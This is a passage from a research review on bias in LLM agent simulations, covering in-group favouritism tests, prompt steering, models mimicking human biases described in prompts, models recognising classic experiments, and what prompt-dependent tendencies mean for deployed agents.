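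Claude Opus 5.5 looked as even-handed as Astra in live play, and its label and history effects were as close to zero. The scripts show that the two models differ. Opus hardly favoured its own team after a polarised history (0.83), but it favoured the other team after a reversed one (−3.23) and reciprocated an outsider's generosity (−4.02). It copied generosity towards outsiders much more readily than favouritism towards its own side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved like Astra.

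A pair of opposite scripts also gives a simple estimate of directional bias. If the polarised and reversed histories are mirror images, a model influenced only by the history will show equal and opposite favouritism, and the average will be zero. The average is 0.0 for gpt-5.6-terra, −0.1 for Sonnet, −0.6 for Astra and −1.2 for Opus. The Opus average suggests that the model leans somewhat towards the other team whatever the history.

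The evidence has limits. Only three of the 18 models come from a developer other than OpenAI, and Chen gave them only six of the tests. Chen did not test the most capable Claude model. Several of the strongest OpenAI models gave every point to their team-mate after a polarised live history, so the test cannot measure finer differences between them. Chen also tested each model alongside copies of itself, so we don't know how Astra would behave among models that favour their own side from the start. The scripted results suggest that it would favour its own side too.

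### Hints about the expected result

Chen's prompts did not tell agents to favour anyone, but many simulations give agents stronger hints. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The PIMMUR Principles*, audited 42 studies of simulated societies and could evaluate 34 of them. PIMMUR stands for six standards: agents should have varied profiles, interact with one another, remember, receive minimal control, be unaware of the experiment's purpose, and be compared with realistic human data. Only three of the studies met all six.

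Claims about human society need varied profiles and human data, but a test of a model's own bias does not. Zhou and colleagues accept that simpler simulations are useful if researchers present the results as the behaviour of particular models. Minimal control and unawareness matter for both kinds of study.

One of the studies that Zhou and colleagues reproduced followed the spread of fake news, and its prompt told agents to show confirmation bias. With that instruction, 56% of agents ended up believing the news, compared with 33% under a neutral prompt that left it out. Zhou and colleagues also tried the opposite instruction, to favour information that contradicts one's beliefs. They repeated all three versions with five words changed, and the gap between the original and neutral prompts remained, so the exact phrasing did not cause it.

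An instruction in the prompt can also hide a tendency. The original prompt instructed a chain of 15 agents to pass on a message as accurately as possible, and the message changed little. After Zhou and colleagues deleted the request for accuracy, the message drifted from its first version much faster. A tester who used only the original prompt would have missed most of this distortion.

Zhou and colleagues also had five language models check the instructions of all 34 studies for unnecessary steering. The models flagged 65.3% of them. This figure is probably too high, because the models often counted descriptions of an agent's personality as steering, while human experts did not.

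Describing human behaviour in a prompt can lead a model to imitate it, even without an instruction to do so. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They added that people preferred one of them, and gave examples such as choosing 26 Tenits over 28 Tanas. The models then chose between a certain payment and a lottery that paid 10 units, half the time in each currency. When the certain payment was also 10 units, 37.5% of the agents took it only if it came in the popular currency. When it was 5 units, 17% still followed this pattern, although taking the payment halved their expected earnings.

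In a second version, the examples contained no evidence of a preference, because people chose 28 Tenits over 26 Tanas, as anyone would if the currencies were equal in value. The models copied the choice about as strongly as in the first version. Using invented currencies ruled out associations from training, but not the effect of the examples in the prompt.

Yechiam and Tarabeih then tested loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. GPT-4o weighed losses 1.09 times as heavily as gains with nothing to read beforehand, and 1.79 times as heavily after reading the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people. After an abstract that reported almost none, the figure was 1.04. The model adopted the bias even though the abstracts called it one. But the prompt also told the model to answer using only the information provided, so part of the effect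 comes from following that instruction. The study with fictitious results had no such instruction, and both models still followed the reported behaviour, equally strongly whether the supposed experiment had 43 participants or 10,583.

### Recognising the experiment

A language model's training text includes thousands of papers on human behaviour, so a model may have learned what the subjects of a famous experiment did. Barrie and Törnberg object to the naming game for this reason. They gave 14 models the rules and asked whether the setup resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success and how the game would end. Most identified a coordination game and answered that one should repeat a successful choice. Fewer correctly predicted how the game would end. Barrie and Törnberg conclude that the naming game results can't be distinguished from data leakage, in which a model reproduces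 findings from its training text.

They doubt that disguising the game would help, because a model can recognise its structure even when the symbols are unfamiliar. They propose using a completely new game instead, but admit that it is hard to invent one that is also informative about human behaviour.

Models can often recognize an experiment from its instructions. When Zhou and colleagues showed five models the instructions from the 34 simulations, the models correctly inferred the purpose 47.6% of the time on average. But a model that can identify an experiment when asked may not use that knowledge while taking part in it. A simulation of friendships in groups of three provides better evidence, because agents cited the relevant theory in their reasoning. Social balance theory predicts that certain patterns are stable, such as two friends with a common enemy. When agents had to infer relationships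 from conversation instead of reading them in the prompt, the share of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%.

Zhou and colleagues take the fall as a sign that the original agents were acting out the theory. Comparing the results with chance makes this less clear. Under their definition, a group is unbalanced only if exactly two of its three pairs are friends. If a coin toss decided whether each pair became friends or enemies, five of the eight possible patterns would be balanced, or 62.5%. The original result was therefore about what chance would give, while the revised one was far below it and still needs explaining. The conversations also made the task harder, so confusion may have contributed to the fall.

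A preprint posted in August 2026 compared prompts that named a classic experiment with prompts that presented the same task as routine. In the conformity experiment, a subject hears several people give an obviously wrong answer. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B repeated the wrong answer 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, but never in the routine version. Two Llama models did not conform in either version. For gpt-oss-120B, framing effects also appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. Anchoring did not depend on the name. The model's answers followed the anchor when the quantity was invented, but not when the model could recall the answer.

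Naming an experiment in the prompt may instruct the model to behave like the experiment's subjects. A tester could check this by giving a false name, for example calling the conformity task a study of anchoring. If the model still follows the majority, it has recognised the task without its real name. The preprint proposes this control but does not include it.

### Answers to the leakage argument

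Using invented groups and currencies removes the influence of a model's associations with particular names, but not of its knowledge of the general setup. Changing the payoffs is a stronger test, because we wouldn't expect a result recited from memory to change with them. The agents with Tenits and Tanas copied people less when copying cost more, and Chen's label effect shrank when giving cost something.

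Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every letter in the naming game has the same payoff, so there is no published result about which one should win for a model to recall. They repeated Barrie and Törnberg's questions but replaced the last one, on how the game would end, with one about whether it involved a single opponent or a population. Every model answered that it had one opponent. Knowing how a pair settles on a letter would not be enough to bring a whole population to agreement, since pairs that stuck to their first success would remain divided. These populations also gave up an established letter when a committed minority used another one, which models reciting the rule of repeating a success would not have done.

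They concede that the objection is reasonable for other games, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. The typical human result in that game is well known, and in their informal tests in early 2024, most models' responses gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices.

Chen's reversed script is the most direct answer so far, because recall and observation predict opposite choices. A model repeating the findings on minimal groups would favour its own team, but every model favoured the other team. The models could still have been recalling some other finding, since the training text also includes studies of conformity and of repaying favours, and either would predict the reversal.

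That remaining doubt matters a great deal for claims about human society or about conventions that arise spontaneously, but less for a test of bias. All of a model's habits come from its training, and an applicant rejected because the model learned a famous result is no better off than one rejected for another reason. The tester needs to know whether the behaviour will appear outside the experiment.

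### When a prompt-dependent tendency matters in use

A tendency that depends on the prompt matters if the prompts in actual use contain whatever triggers it, so Chen's free task may be more relevant than the costly one for many applications. A model that ranks job applicants, divides a budget between departments or passes customers' requests to suppliers usually gives up nothing itself. For such a model, gpt-4.1-mini's label effect of 6.23 points in the free task is a better guide to the risk than its 1.84 points in the costly task. Chen treats the large effects in the free task as largely an artefact because they shrink when the agent has something to lose, but the costly task is closer to the position of an agent that trades or shares resources on its own account.

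Group labels are also common in practice, since developers often give agents roles or personas. *From Single to Societal* (Li, Liu and Feng, 2026) found that agents conform more to others with the same persona, across several models, group sizes and numbers of rounds. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) studies the label "human", which is hard to avoid in use. Its 64 agents divide rewards either between two groups of agents or between their own group and one that the prompt describes as human. Comparing the two cases shows whether the word "human" changes the division, and no person needs to take part.

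Sensitivity to wording is reassuring only if the developer knows which wording the model will see. gpt-4.1-mini's history effect disappeared in plain prose, so an application that uses plain prose might be safe from it, while one that passes the history as a formatted log might not. An average over four wordings would not describe either application. The tester should first run the application's own prompt, including the logs, labels and notes its software adds, and then vary it to see how easily a later edit could bring the tendency back. If outsiders can write part of the prompt, as customers and other companies' agents often can, the worst result among the variants is more informative than the average, because someone who benefits from the bias can choose the words that produce it.
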